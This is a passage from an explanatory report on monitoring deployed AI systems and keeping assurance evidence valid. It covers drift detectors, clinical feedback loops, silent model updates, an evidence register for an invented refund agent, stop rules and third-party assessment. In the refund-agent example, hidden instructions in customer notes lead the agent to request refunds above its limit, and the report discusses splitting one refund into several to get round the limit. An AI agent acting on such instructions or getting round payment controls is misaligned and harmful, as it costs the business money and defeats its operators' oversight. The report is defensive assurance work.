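| Alarm | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| One reply reveals a private person's address | Block similar questions at once, then investigate | Duty manager with power to switch the service off |
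| Errors about tax pass the stop threshold | Suspend tax answers until reviewers find the cause | Service owner |
| The search index fails to update overnight | Repair it the same day | Engineer on call |
| The mix of topics shifts but accuracy holds | Discuss it at the weekly meeting | Data analyst |

The evidence that such arrangements work is thin. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and included only 18. They conclude that monitoring leads to action more readily when an organisation links it to a procedure for correcting faults.

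### Detectors on real data

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight detectors that don't need correct answers to compare against, including their own, D3M. D3M samples many slight variants of a model's predictions and measures how often they disagree with the model. Before release, the team records how much disagreement is normal. In use, an unusually high rate raises an alarm. The theory is that the variants disagree most on the kinds of cases the model handles badly.

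No detector performed best on every dataset. One that trains a classifier to tell old data from new detected the harmful change 98% of the time with 50 heart disease cases from different hospitals, but only 4% of the time with 50 everyday photographs from a newer collection. Nguyen and colleagues report that D3M detected it 69% of the time on the heart data, with large variation between runs, and 74% of the time on the photographs. D3M's main advantage was that it raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the alternatives on later hospital records, where the model still worked despite the passage of time.

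*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested label-free monitoring on records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals. The study used a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks and a detector that compared the pattern of a model's outputs between periods. The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive one. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The detector found both shifts, and the mortality model became worse for several groups of patients. After the BNP change, its AUROC fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system.

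An engineer might have expected the new troponin test to cause problems without thinking to ask about ordering habits. The results also depended on the period compared. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic with earlier years, but with a moving 14-day window they detected one in April 2020, during Ontario's first lockdown.

These results give no reason to trust a detector just because it did well elsewhere. A team can test a detector by replaying its own past data, adding faults it cares about, such as a missing field or a new age group, and counting how many the detector catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

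### When the right answer is late or missing

An error chart needs *ground truth*, the correct answer or real outcome. Tan (2025) notes in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that much research on drift assumes ground truth is available immediately. In Kopanitsa's four systems, it took from one day to eight weeks to arrive. If it arrives eight weeks late and a weekly CUSUM takes ten more weeks to detect a small shift, the team will learn of the shift more than four months after it began.

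The team can shorten the wait by choosing an earlier outcome, such as a corrected tax return instead of a final penalty. It should also group results by prediction date and leave out groups whose outcomes are still incomplete. Otherwise, the latest month may look unusually good because some bad outcomes haven't been recorded yet.

A chatbot's answers may never have an outcome to be checked against, so people have to supply the ground truth. Checking 400 answers a week at six minutes each takes 40 hours, about one full-time job. Checking 200 halves the work but raises the upper control limit from 8.3% to 9.6%, so larger faults go unnoticed for longer.

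The sample must be random, at least in part. For example, a chatbot might give 10,000 answers in a week, of which automatic checks flag 500. Reviewers read 100 flagged answers and find 30 wrong, then read 100 unflagged answers and find two wrong. The estimated number of wrong answers is 0.30 × 500 + 0.02 × 9,500, or 340, and more than half of them are among the unflagged answers.

Two errors in 100 is also an imprecise result, since the true rate for unflagged answers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. The team would learn more by moving some reviewers from flagged to unflagged answers. It may also want extra checks for small groups, because a random sample of 400 answers contains only about eight to a group that makes up 2% of users. The overall figure should then weight each group by its real size.

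Some systems determine which cases are checked, and therefore which correct answers become known. A benefits office that investigates only the applications its model flags will learn how many flags were wrong, but not how many errors the model missed. It could estimate the missed errors by also investigating a random sample of unflagged applications. This would mean investigating people whom nobody suspects, so the office should keep the sample small and not delay their payments.

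When correct answers are unavailable, *proxies* can partly substitute for them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) lists methods based on a model's own uncertainty or on a second model. Neither measures accuracy directly, so a team should periodically check whether its proxy still rises and falls with the errors that reviewers find. Complaints, for example, may drop because answers improved or because the complaint form moved.

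### When a prediction changes the outcome

Even complete and prompt outcome data can mislead if people act on the predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see the warning and give fluids and steroids. The patient's blood pressure stays up, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

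In this invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations among them.

| | If nobody acts | If doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of flags that look right | 60% | 30% |
| Share of deteriorations that the model flagged | 75% | 60% |

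The model hasn't changed, and 30 people are better off. But an error chart would show errors rising sharply, and a manager might switch the model off.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations. When a model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct flags was off by about 65% in relative terms, and observed sensitivity by about 40%, although true performance stayed constant.

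They propose a correction that adds back the harm prevented:

*true share of correct flags = observed share + (prevented cases ÷ all patients) ÷ share of patients flagged*

In the example, this is 0.30 + (0.03 ÷ 0.10), or 60%. Nobody can observe how many cases were prevented, so the team has to estimate how well the treatment works for these patients. An unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients would distort that estimate. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it has not yet been tested on real monitoring data.

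A hospital could instead withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes. Ansari and colleagues accept that this gives accurate figures but object that it may put those patients at risk once the tool is part of normal care. The objection is weaker in the first months of use, when nobody yet knows whether the tool helps. Tracking outcomes across all patients avoids the ethical problem, but the model can then get credit for improvements caused by a season with little flu.

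Another approach uses CUSUM charts that account for treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring can still be valid under certain assumptions about who gets treated, but if doctors trust the model too much, its deterioration can take longer to detect.

This effect may account for part of the decline that Kopanitsa found. Staff acted on the warnings from the intensive care and sepsis systems, and both systems' risk estimates became too high on average, which successful treatment would also cause. The association with missing data suggests a real fault, but both explanations could be true.

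A prediction can also come true because people act on it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. Because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, these patients now die even sooner, and the model separates them from patients with slower-growing tumours at least as well as before.

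An accuracy chart would wrongly show success here and failure in the sepsis example. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after people start using it for decisions has not changed any outcomes. When a system prompts action, a team therefore needs to track who receives treatment and how they fare, as well as accuracy.

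### FAMOS: monitoring across two hospital trusts

A British study tried to monitor inputs, outputs and human behaviour together. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial tools for reading chest X-rays at two NHS trusts. The system was federated, meaning that each trust processed its own images and shared only summary figures. The study was a simulation on 898 past X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other, so it did not affect patient care. Results reached the dashboard in 20 seconds on average.

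To check inputs, FAMOS turned each X-ray into a list of numbers and flagged images unlike the rest. At the first site it flagged 78 of 898 images, and most of those had real problems, such as a badly positioned patient. However, the method sets its threshold near the 90th percentile of the scores, so it would flag about 10% of almost any collection, and the number flagged is not evidence of whether the images were good or bad.

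FAMOS monitored outputs with CUSUM charts adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each chart tested for a doubling or halving of the odds that a tool would report a given finding, such as a mass in the chest. Four findings triggered an alarm, three for one tool and one for the other, although neither supplier had updated its model. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of charts. Eighty charts at that rate would produce four false alarms on average, so chance could explain some or all of the alarms.

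To monitor human behaviour, the study had four readers at each site accept or reject the tools' results on 180 X-rays over three months. Agreement stayed level at the first site. At the second, it rose from about 70% to 83% over ten sessions, according to the statistical model. No single reader's chart crossed its limit. The readers at the second site might have been learning when the tools were right, or they might have stopped checking carefully (*automation bias*). They were also more junior and fitted the work around their normal duties. The study can't separate these explanations without ground truth.

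The platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the second site's records, so the results for inputs and outputs cover only the first site. A hospital investigating a complaint two months after the event would also find the raw data gone.

Luis and colleagues conclude that this kind of monitoring is feasible, and their study supports that. It doesn't show that FAMOS catches dangerous faults, because the researchers didn't introduce any deliberately or test what hospitals would do after an alarm. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

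### Monitoring open-ended text

A chatbot's answers don't come in fixed categories that can be counted, so a team has to create some. The simplest are based on properties that ordinary software can check, such as whether the chatbot refused the question, how long its answer is, and whether its links work. A jump in refusals may mean that a safeguard has become too strict, that the supplier has altered the model, or that people have started asking about something new.

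Software can track what people ask by converting each question into numbers that represent its meaning, much as FAMOS did with X-rays, and grouping similar questions. The team can then apply the stability index to the groups. If a growing group fits no known topic, it is worth having a person read the questions, because the chatbot's tests probably didn't cover them.

A team can also ask the chatbot the same 300 questions every night and score its answers against reference answers. Since the questions don't change, a drop in the score points to a problem with the model, the search index or the instructions rather than a change in what users ask. Experts have to update the reference answers whenever the guidance changes, or the chatbot will lose marks for answers that follow the new guidance. Scores will vary a little from night to night, so the team needs a control chart here too.

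Automated judges can score far more real replies than people can, but their accuracy can drift too. The judge in the earlier example flagged 12% of replies when 8.2% were bad. If an update made it pass 93% of acceptable replies instead of 95%, it would flag almost 14%, even though the chatbot was no worse. Human reviewers should keep rating a random sample, and whenever the judge changes, the team should rerun it on a stored set of rated replies.

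That sample should consist of whole conversations, because a chatbot may answer each question acceptably and still mislead someone over the course of ten. Reviewers also need enough expertise to recognise an error. If the chatbot gives the owner of the gifted house a clear, polite but wrong answer, the owner has no reason to complain until the tax bill arrives, and a reviewer who doesn't know the tax rules would probably miss the error too.

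## Keeping evidence valid when the system changes

A test result describes the system as it was when tested. Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers questions about returns and pays refunds, and staff test it thoroughly in March. In April the supplier updates the model, a manager lets the agent pay larger refunds, and the returns policy moves to a new database. After these changes, the March results may no longer apply.

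### How models change

Suppliers usually offer a model under both an *alias*, which points to whichever version they currently recommend, and a *snapshot* name, which identifies one fixed version. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) gives the example of the alias gpt-4o and the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20. A team that uses the alias may get a different model without changing anything itself.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report that the name deepseek-chat stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. They also scored nine suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what they disclose about changes. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one the supplier had tested.

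A new version can be better on average and still be worse at something the shop needs. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three OpenAI models 900 benchmark questions, 50 times each. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on a test of following instructions rose by 1.9 percentage points. Yet on 8.3% of the questions, the newer model's success rate fell by at least 20 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

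Staying on an old snapshot only postpones the problem, because suppliers retire their models. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied how programmers on GitHub replaced retired models. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. In one case, the software returned "Golden Retriever" as every animal's breed, which hid the failure. Only 4.5% of the programmers' notes on their changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, though some programmers may have tested without saying so.

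### Recording what the evidence depends on

To keep evidence valid when a system changes, a team should first record exactly what it tested, including the model snapshot, prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, safeguards and monitors. Researchers often omit even the model snapshot. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies of generative AI, chosen for variety, and found that only seven identified the model version precisely.

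A model's behavior may change even when its snapshot name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that used extended reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in none later, at a low reasoning setting and under the same fixed identifier. The team should therefore record the test date as well as the snapshot name, and regularly repeat a few fixed questions, which may reveal a change the supplier hasn't announced.

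Next, the team lists the components that each piece of evidence depends on. To decide whether a component belongs on the list, the team can ask whether changing it could have changed the result. For example, the accuracy of the agent's answers depends on the model, the prompt and the policy documents, but not on the software that sends payments.

Each piece of evidence also needs an expiry date, mainly to catch changes that nobody noticed. The right period depends on what the evidence is about. Iacono points out that a claim about a model's accuracy can go out of date with the next release, while a finding about how people work with the tool may last much longer.

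When something changes, the team withdraws only the evidence that depends on it. The team can usually keep the test itself. According to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), the task definitions, reference answers and scoring rules often survive a model update, but claims about the model's outputs need new evidence if the update is substantial.

### A refund agent, change by change

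In this invented example, the agent may pay refunds of up to £100. A check on the shop's payment server rejects anything larger, whatever the model outputs. The table shows what the shop should do with its evidence for five claims after each of four changes.

| Claim | New model version | New returns policy | Limit rises to £200 | Payment server updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% of answers about returns are accurate | Withdraw and retest | Retest questions about the changed rules | Keep | Keep |
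| The server rejects every refund above the limit | Keep | Keep | Retest at the new limit | Withdraw and retest |
| Instructions hidden in a customer's message rarely make the agent request a refund | Withdraw and retest | Keep | Review, because each success now costs more | Keep |
| The server shows the agent only the logged-in customer's data | Keep | Keep | Keep | Withdraw and retest |
| Staff learn of a blocked refund within an hour | Review, because there may be more attempts | Keep | Review | Retest the alerts |

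A new model invalidates earlier tests of answer quality because the model writes the answers. It can't change the result of testing the server's check, which only compares two numbers. Testers can run that test by sending the server a request for £5,000 without involving the model.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI systems that analyse research data. If a system can choose only among fixed analyses, and the overall rule is valid whichever analysis it chooses, a team can replace the model without validating the rule again, but giving the system a new kind of input requires new validation.

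However, the limit would not stop a new model from responding to a demand for £300 by paying three refunds of £100. The claim about the server would still be true, but the shop would lose £300. The shop therefore also needs a daily limit for each customer, with its own claim and test.

The example adapts one by Srivastava, who is more cautious about the limit. In Srivastava's version, the evidence that large refunds fail depends critically on the model, so a major model change invalidates it. That caution makes sense if the testers provoked the model into requesting the refunds, because a new model might word its requests in a way that nobody has tried. If they sent requests straight to the server in every format it accepts, repeating the test for a new model would add little.

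### R-BED's register and rules

R-BED, the method Srivastava published in November 2026, turns these steps into rules. Its *Evidence Validity Register* lists each piece of evidence with the configuration tested, the conditions, the date, the owner, a review date and the changes that would undermine the evidence. The register also classifies the evidence's dependencies as critical, relevant or peripheral. The size of a change determines what happens to the evidence.

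| Size of change | Critical dependency | Relevant dependency | Peripheral dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the current use until a deadline, but it can't justify giving the system more power. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported is unresolved again. An entry that lists no dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so a team can't avoid work by leaving that field blank.

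Somebody still has to decide how big a change is, and a supplier's version number is a poor guide. Xu and Wu compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, a seemingly minor update, and found reliable changes, for better or worse, on 13% to 23% of questions, depending on the benchmark. Small changes can also add up, so twenty minor edits to a prompt could rewrite the agent's instructions without triggering a retest. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and suggests organisations set a limit on accumulated changes.

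Eight further rules govern permission to operate. A named person must grant it, and it can't outlast the evidence it depends on. A system can't go into full use if a test has refuted one of its important claims, or if a claim tied to severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. In either case, restricted use is allowed only if a safeguard outside the model has been shown to block the harm. Where the harm could be severe or irreversible, some of the evidence must come from outside the team that built or runs the system, and the person who approves the system can't be its evaluator or business owner.

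Srivastava tries the rules on the invented refund agent. Testers hide instructions in 20 notes, and three lead the agent to request a refund above the limit. In 25 forced attempts, no such refund goes through, but with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as 13.7%. That exceeds the 10% maximum for the pilot, so the claim is unresolved. The developers add an independent check on the server, and independent reviewers make 60 further attempts. None succeeds, which lowers the upper bound on the rate to 6.0%.

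R-BED still does not allow full use, because no evidence from realistic operation shows that unauthorised refunds never go through. It does allow a 30-day pilot on 5% of customer requests. A 10% maximum is very loose for a safeguard on payments, and Srivastava says general release would need a far lower one.

The example shows that someone can follow the rules from start to finish, but not that the rules prevent harm. Srivastava writes that none of the method's components "has been empirically validated". The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost. Srivastava also warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

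### Agents that employees build

A lawyer who builds an agent in an afternoon is unlikely to maintain a register like this. Levy and Berger designed their July 2026 framework for employees like this. The employee describes the agent's task, sources and expected output in plain language, and the organisation's software turns the description into checks.

The software begins with a *dependency map*, which lists the agent's models, prompts, tools, files, permissions and schedules, along with whatever relies on its output. A *readiness contract* then sets the minimum conditions for using the agent. For an agent that extracts facts from technical documents, the contract might require that:

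- the agent can reach the documents and the search index
- test searches return current, relevant material
- the tools return the expected fields
- the output contains every required field
- the agent has a valid owner and somebody to whom problems can be escalated.

The software runs these checks on a schedule and after relevant changes. When a check fails, the software records the type of fault, its severity and a suggested repair. For a minor agent, it may notify only the owner. If a regular business process relies on the agent, the software also alerts an administrator, and the organisation may restrict the agent until it passes.

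Levy and Berger tested a prototype, a customised version of ChatGPT, on their six scenarios. Four contained a visible fault: a missing source, a missing output field, a tool error or an agent without an owner. The prototype correctly classified all four agents as not ready. The other two scenarios lacked the information needed for a judgement, and the prototype reported this instead of guessing.

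That restraint is useful, since an auditor that claims to have checked a setting it cannot see is worse than no auditor. But six scenarios can't show how many real faults the prototype would miss, how many false alarms it would raise or how much sooner staff would repair a fault. The prototype also needs an external scheduler to run continuously, and an update to its own language model could change its judgements.

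For the refund agent, this kind of check would quickly find an expired connection to the payment server, but it would catch a new model's wrong answers about returns only if the contract included suitable sample questions.

### Assurance cases that change with the evidence

An assurance case links each claim to its evidence, so it can show which conclusions are in doubt when a piece of evidence is no longer valid. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) observes that traditional cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes that people manage. AI agents make all three assumptions less reliable, and a case updated once a year will soon be wrong.

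Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update a case automatically. They attach an indicator to a claim and express confidence in the claim as three numbers that add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, these are:

*belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)*

*disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)*

*uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)*

One example is software that detects traffic cones for a self-driving vehicle. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. In use, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and records a failure whenever the software misses at least half the nearby cones in a frame.

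If two of the ten frames failed, adding the ten results to the earlier counts would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because thousands of old observations outweigh ten new ones. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that immediately moves some belief to disbelief. In their simulation, belief in the claim fell after a failure and recovered slowly.

The penalty makes the case respond quickly, but it deliberately departs from the usual rules for updating probabilities, so a belief of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the claim is true. The monitor also had the position of every cone because the road was simulated. A real road would require another way to count the misses.

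Abeywickrama and colleagues plan a fuller process for their inspection robot. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, such as 0.95, the software reopens it. After a change to the system, the software sorts the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then decide what to redo first, based on each claim's importance to safety and the estimated cost of new evidence. So far the researchers have built only the part that works at the design stage.

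### Finding the claims that a change affects

All these methods need an accurate list of dependencies, and nobody has a reliable way to produce one. This problem predates modern AI. IEC 61508, a safety standard for electronic systems, requires an analysis after certain modifications of which software modules are affected and which safety work to repeat (*Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, 2016).

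de la Vara, Borg and colleagues (2016), in *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*, asked 97 practitioners in 28 countries how they did this. Most often they worked entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was poor software support. The survey's authors count the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket among the accidents caused by inadequate analysis. The opposite error is also common. Research that Abeywickrama and colleagues review found that such analyses tend to be too pessimistic, which leads teams to replace evidence that was still good.

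Engineers can often trace which parts of an ordinary program use a function they have changed, but they have no comparable way to tell which of a language model's answers will differ after the model is altered. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (Britto, 2026), a position paper from the telecoms company Ericsson, lists automatically identifying which claims are affected among six unsolved problems. Britto proposes an architecture to address them but has not built it.

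Changing the model may affect a claim that nobody thought to list. When Xu and Wu moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A customer might not notice such differences, but a payment server that expects "50.00" could reject "£50". A shop that retested only the accuracy of the agent's answers would miss this problem.

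A team can look for such effects inexpensively by running the old and new versions on the same stored requests. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from passing a case to staff to paying a refund. If this happens in 30 of 1,000 requests, the figure is 3%, and somebody should read all 30. The team should also run the old version twice, since some outcomes will vary by chance. The measure can't detect a wrong return deadline if both versions gave an answer, so the team still has to score accuracy separately.

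### When a retest is worth its cost

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its supplier releases a new model version and reinstating it only after it passes new tests. The paper allows no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. This avoids relying on stale evidence, but the shop's customers would have to wait for their refunds during the suspension. If the shop uses a fixed snapshot of the model, it can keep the old version running while it tests the new one. Suspension makes more sense when the supplier has already replaced the model.

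There may be little time to retest a system before its model is retired. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to Kim. That is about 42 working days, and AIDX needed 40 working days to test JobStreet's feature in Singapore. Repeating the test would be faster because the test data would already exist, but it might still leave little time for repairs.

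A quick retest can also miss changes. Xu and Wu cite a study of smaller models in which asking each question once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed. Their own method produced 45,000 answers per model, which is too many for experts to score. A sensible compromise is to repeat the automatically scored questions many times and give experts only the answers that appear to have changed.

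Iacono argues that repeating every test after each release would be costly and often unnecessary, and that the effort should depend on the stakes. Suppose the shop estimates a 10% chance that a new model will give wrong answers in an extra 2% of its 50,000 monthly conversations, at £5 per mistake. The expected cost of skipping the retest would be 0.10 × 0.02 × 50,000 × £5 = £500 a month. An £8,000 retest would take 16 months to pay for itself, even if it found the fault and the shop fixed it at once. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that businesses have had to replace models roughly every 12 months, so the shop might have replaced the model by then. At £50 per mistake, the retest would pay for itself in under two months.

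The 10% figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out rare, severe harm. Many tests cost almost nothing, so the shop can repeat them after every change, even one that shouldn't matter. For example, it can send its server a few hundred oversized refund requests. The list of dependencies is most useful for deciding when to repeat expensive work, such as expert review.

### Continue, restrict, repair or stop

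Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a gate that blocks an update if it fails in any category of risk, even if its average score improves. They tried the idea by hand on 25 programming prompts and several Claude models. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable between versions, but structured output, which other software has to read, changed more. They chose the gate's thresholds by intuition and leave open how to set them properly.

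The shop can sometimes keep the system running after a failed gate. If the new model passes every test, the shop can continue and renew its permission with a new expiry date. If the model answers accurately but follows hidden instructions, the shop can restrict it to answering questions while staff pay the refunds. If it writes refund requests in the wrong format, developers can repair the fault and test again while the old version stays in service. If a refund above the limit has gone through, the shop should stop the agent from paying any refunds. R-BED adds a fifth option, passing the decision to someone with more authority.

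Some restrictions can take effect automatically. Britto suggests that an agent should lose a power as soon as the evidence supporting it becomes invalid. The shop's software could withdraw the agent's permission to pay refunds when a retest deadline passes.

A stop rule needs a trigger that different people would interpret in the same way. "Stop all refunds if one above the limit is paid" is clear, but with "stop if there are serious problems", people could argue during an incident about what counts as serious. One refund above the limit proves that the safeguard failed, while one wrong answer about a return deadline proves very little because the shop has accepted that up to 5% of answers will be wrong. For measures that vary, such as this error rate, Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a fall in confidence lasts for a set period or number of observations.

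The person on duty must be able to stop the agent without first asking the sales director, and the switch must work even if the model misbehaves. The shop also needs a way to do the work without the agent. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) describes a similar fallback for vehicles and drones, where a monitor that detects danger hands control to a simpler, verified controller.

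For refunds, the simpler controller would probably be a queue for human staff. If the agent handles 2,000 requests a day and each takes a person three minutes, staff will need 100 hours a day to do the same work. A shop with four people on the desk will be reluctant to use its stop rule, so it should decide beforehand which refunds can wait. It could also return to the previous model, but only until the supplier retires it.

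The rule should also state what must happen before the agent restarts. For serious harm, R-BED requires someone outside the repair team to verify the fix, and the failure must lead to a change in the tests. The shop can rehearse this on a quiet morning by switching off refunds for ten minutes and checking that the requests reach a person.

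## Who checks the evidence

The developers of the shop's refund agent could run all of these tests themselves. They know the system best, but they also want it to pass. R-BED requires outside evidence only where the harm could be severe or irreversible, so in all other cases the shop has to decide who should check.

| Who checks | What they can see | What it costs | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
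| The team that built the system | Everything, including shortcuts that nobody wrote down | Little beyond the team's own time | The team is marking its own work, often with a release date to meet |
| A separate internal function, such as risk or internal audit | Most things, if senior managers make the team cooperate | Permanent staff with enough skill to argue with developers | The checkers' employer wants the system to succeed |
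| A third party | Whatever the company agrees to show | A fee, plus the company's own staff time | The company usually chooses the checker, pays the bill and may hire the same firm again |

Developers are hard to replace for routine tests, because a change they make in the morning may need testing that afternoon. But their mistakes tend to carry over into their tests. If they think the returns policy allows 30 days when it allows 28, their reference answers will contain the same error, and an agent that answers 30 will be marked correct.

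An internal reviewer who reads the policy would catch that. Whether the reviewer can safely report it depends on who their boss is. A director who needs the agent to meet a sales target is a poor choice. Bank supervisors have long expected banks to separate the people who check models from those who build them.

Outside assessors have usually seen similar systems, but they start with no knowledge of the one they are checking. A company that uses them should plan for its own staff's time too, since testing the hiring tool SAVOS took its developer almost as long as it took the outside firm.

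The label "third-party" can also mislead. Kim and colleagues use it for anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys a system, which could include the company's own audit department. A customer who reads "third-party assured" would probably assume a separate organisation did the work.

Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* recommends both internal and external assurance. At the shop, developers might test every change, an internal reviewer might repeat a sample of their tests each month, and an outside firm might try to get around the refund limit once a year.

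### A prototype for third-party assurance

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, published a detailed design for an outside inspection. It has four parts:

1. A *responsibility matrix* shows how involved each group should be at each stage, from the first case for building the system to monitoring it in use. The groups are leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and affected communities.
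2. An *interview protocol* gives the assessor questions for each group. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents.
3. A *maturity matrix* describes four levels of practice: lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading. It grades the process and the outcome separately. On whether a system fits the organisation's work, for example, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how staff do the job now, and the outcome grade on whether the system actually fits.
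4. A *report template* turns these assessments into recommendations and one of four overall grades. The assessor can find that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them without evidence of best practice, or meets best practice. The remaining grade means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge.

That last grade is a good idea because, if the report is published, readers can see that a company withheld its records.

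The researchers tried the design on two systems. They interviewed four employees of a large company about a tool that tagged business documents, and seven people involved with a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their views. Three had worked at large financial companies, two were lawyers at a car manufacturer, and one directed a non-profit.

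The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would have missed. The document tool came from pressure to be seen "doing something in the AI domain", despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and it never went into use. In the housing project, a member of staff wanted to know how the model's results would affect people seeking help, but could not find out. Kim and colleagues conclude that an outside check may be most valuable before anyone builds the system. That seems right for the document tool. However, the study had no comparison group, and a few frank conversations might have revealed the same problems without a matrix.

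The researchers in this trial also did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they could not properly test how the matrix grades outcomes. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities, and one housing worker doubted that people seeking housing would understand the questions. Both trials covered work already done, and some of the people who had done it had left.

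The researchers ran the trials themselves, so the experts could only predict how easily others could use the method. Some expected different assessors to reach different judgements. One found the design too high-level, and another thought it suited general-purpose AI less well. Kim and colleagues present their findings as early evidence and call for long-term studies. Their funders included a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accountancy firm that sells assurance.

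### Why outside checks are scarce

One of the experts, a lawyer, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. British figures suggest that such reluctance is common. DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). It valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024, but found that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it.

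The ministry thought the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. A 2024 UK government study had estimated that it could exceed £6.53 billion in the same year. These official estimates differ by a factor of almost three, so neither is much use for planning.

Access is one obstacle. Depending on the job, an assessor may need the system's requirements, its inputs and outputs, the model itself, records of changes and monitoring, or documents about how the organisation manages it. Testing the shop's refund limit requires little more than a test account, but finding out why the agent obeyed a hidden instruction requires its prompts and logs. Companies worry about giving away trade secrets, and some, unsure what an assessor needs, fear handing over too much. As one technical remedy, DSIT points to a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the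 non-profit OpenMined created secure environments for evaluating models.

Even the government's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). A private firm with a contract may get better access, but only to what the client agrees to include in the contract.

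Qualified assessors are also scarce. An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and the sector in which the system operates. The Alan Turing Institute found in research for the ministry that assurance firms train AI auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive or teach too little of practical use.

Buyers, meanwhile, have no agreed way to tell a good assessor from a bad one. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but when the roadmap came out, no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. The ministry considered three remedies:

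- certifying or registering individual assessors
- certifying the methods they use, such as a particular kind of bias audit
- accrediting the firms they work for.

It preferred to start with individuals. Methods are still changing, and a certificate could suggest agreement where there is none. Certification can also be slow. In cybersecurity, approval under one international scheme takes six months to a year on average.

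Registering individual assessors would involve more than an exam. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) lists codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices among the marks of a profession. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* adds public registers, protection for complaints and whistleblowing, published disciplinary decisions and the power to strike people off. The disciplinary measures may matter most, because an exam can show that an assessor knows how to find a fault but does not give them a reason to report it when the client does not want to hear about it.

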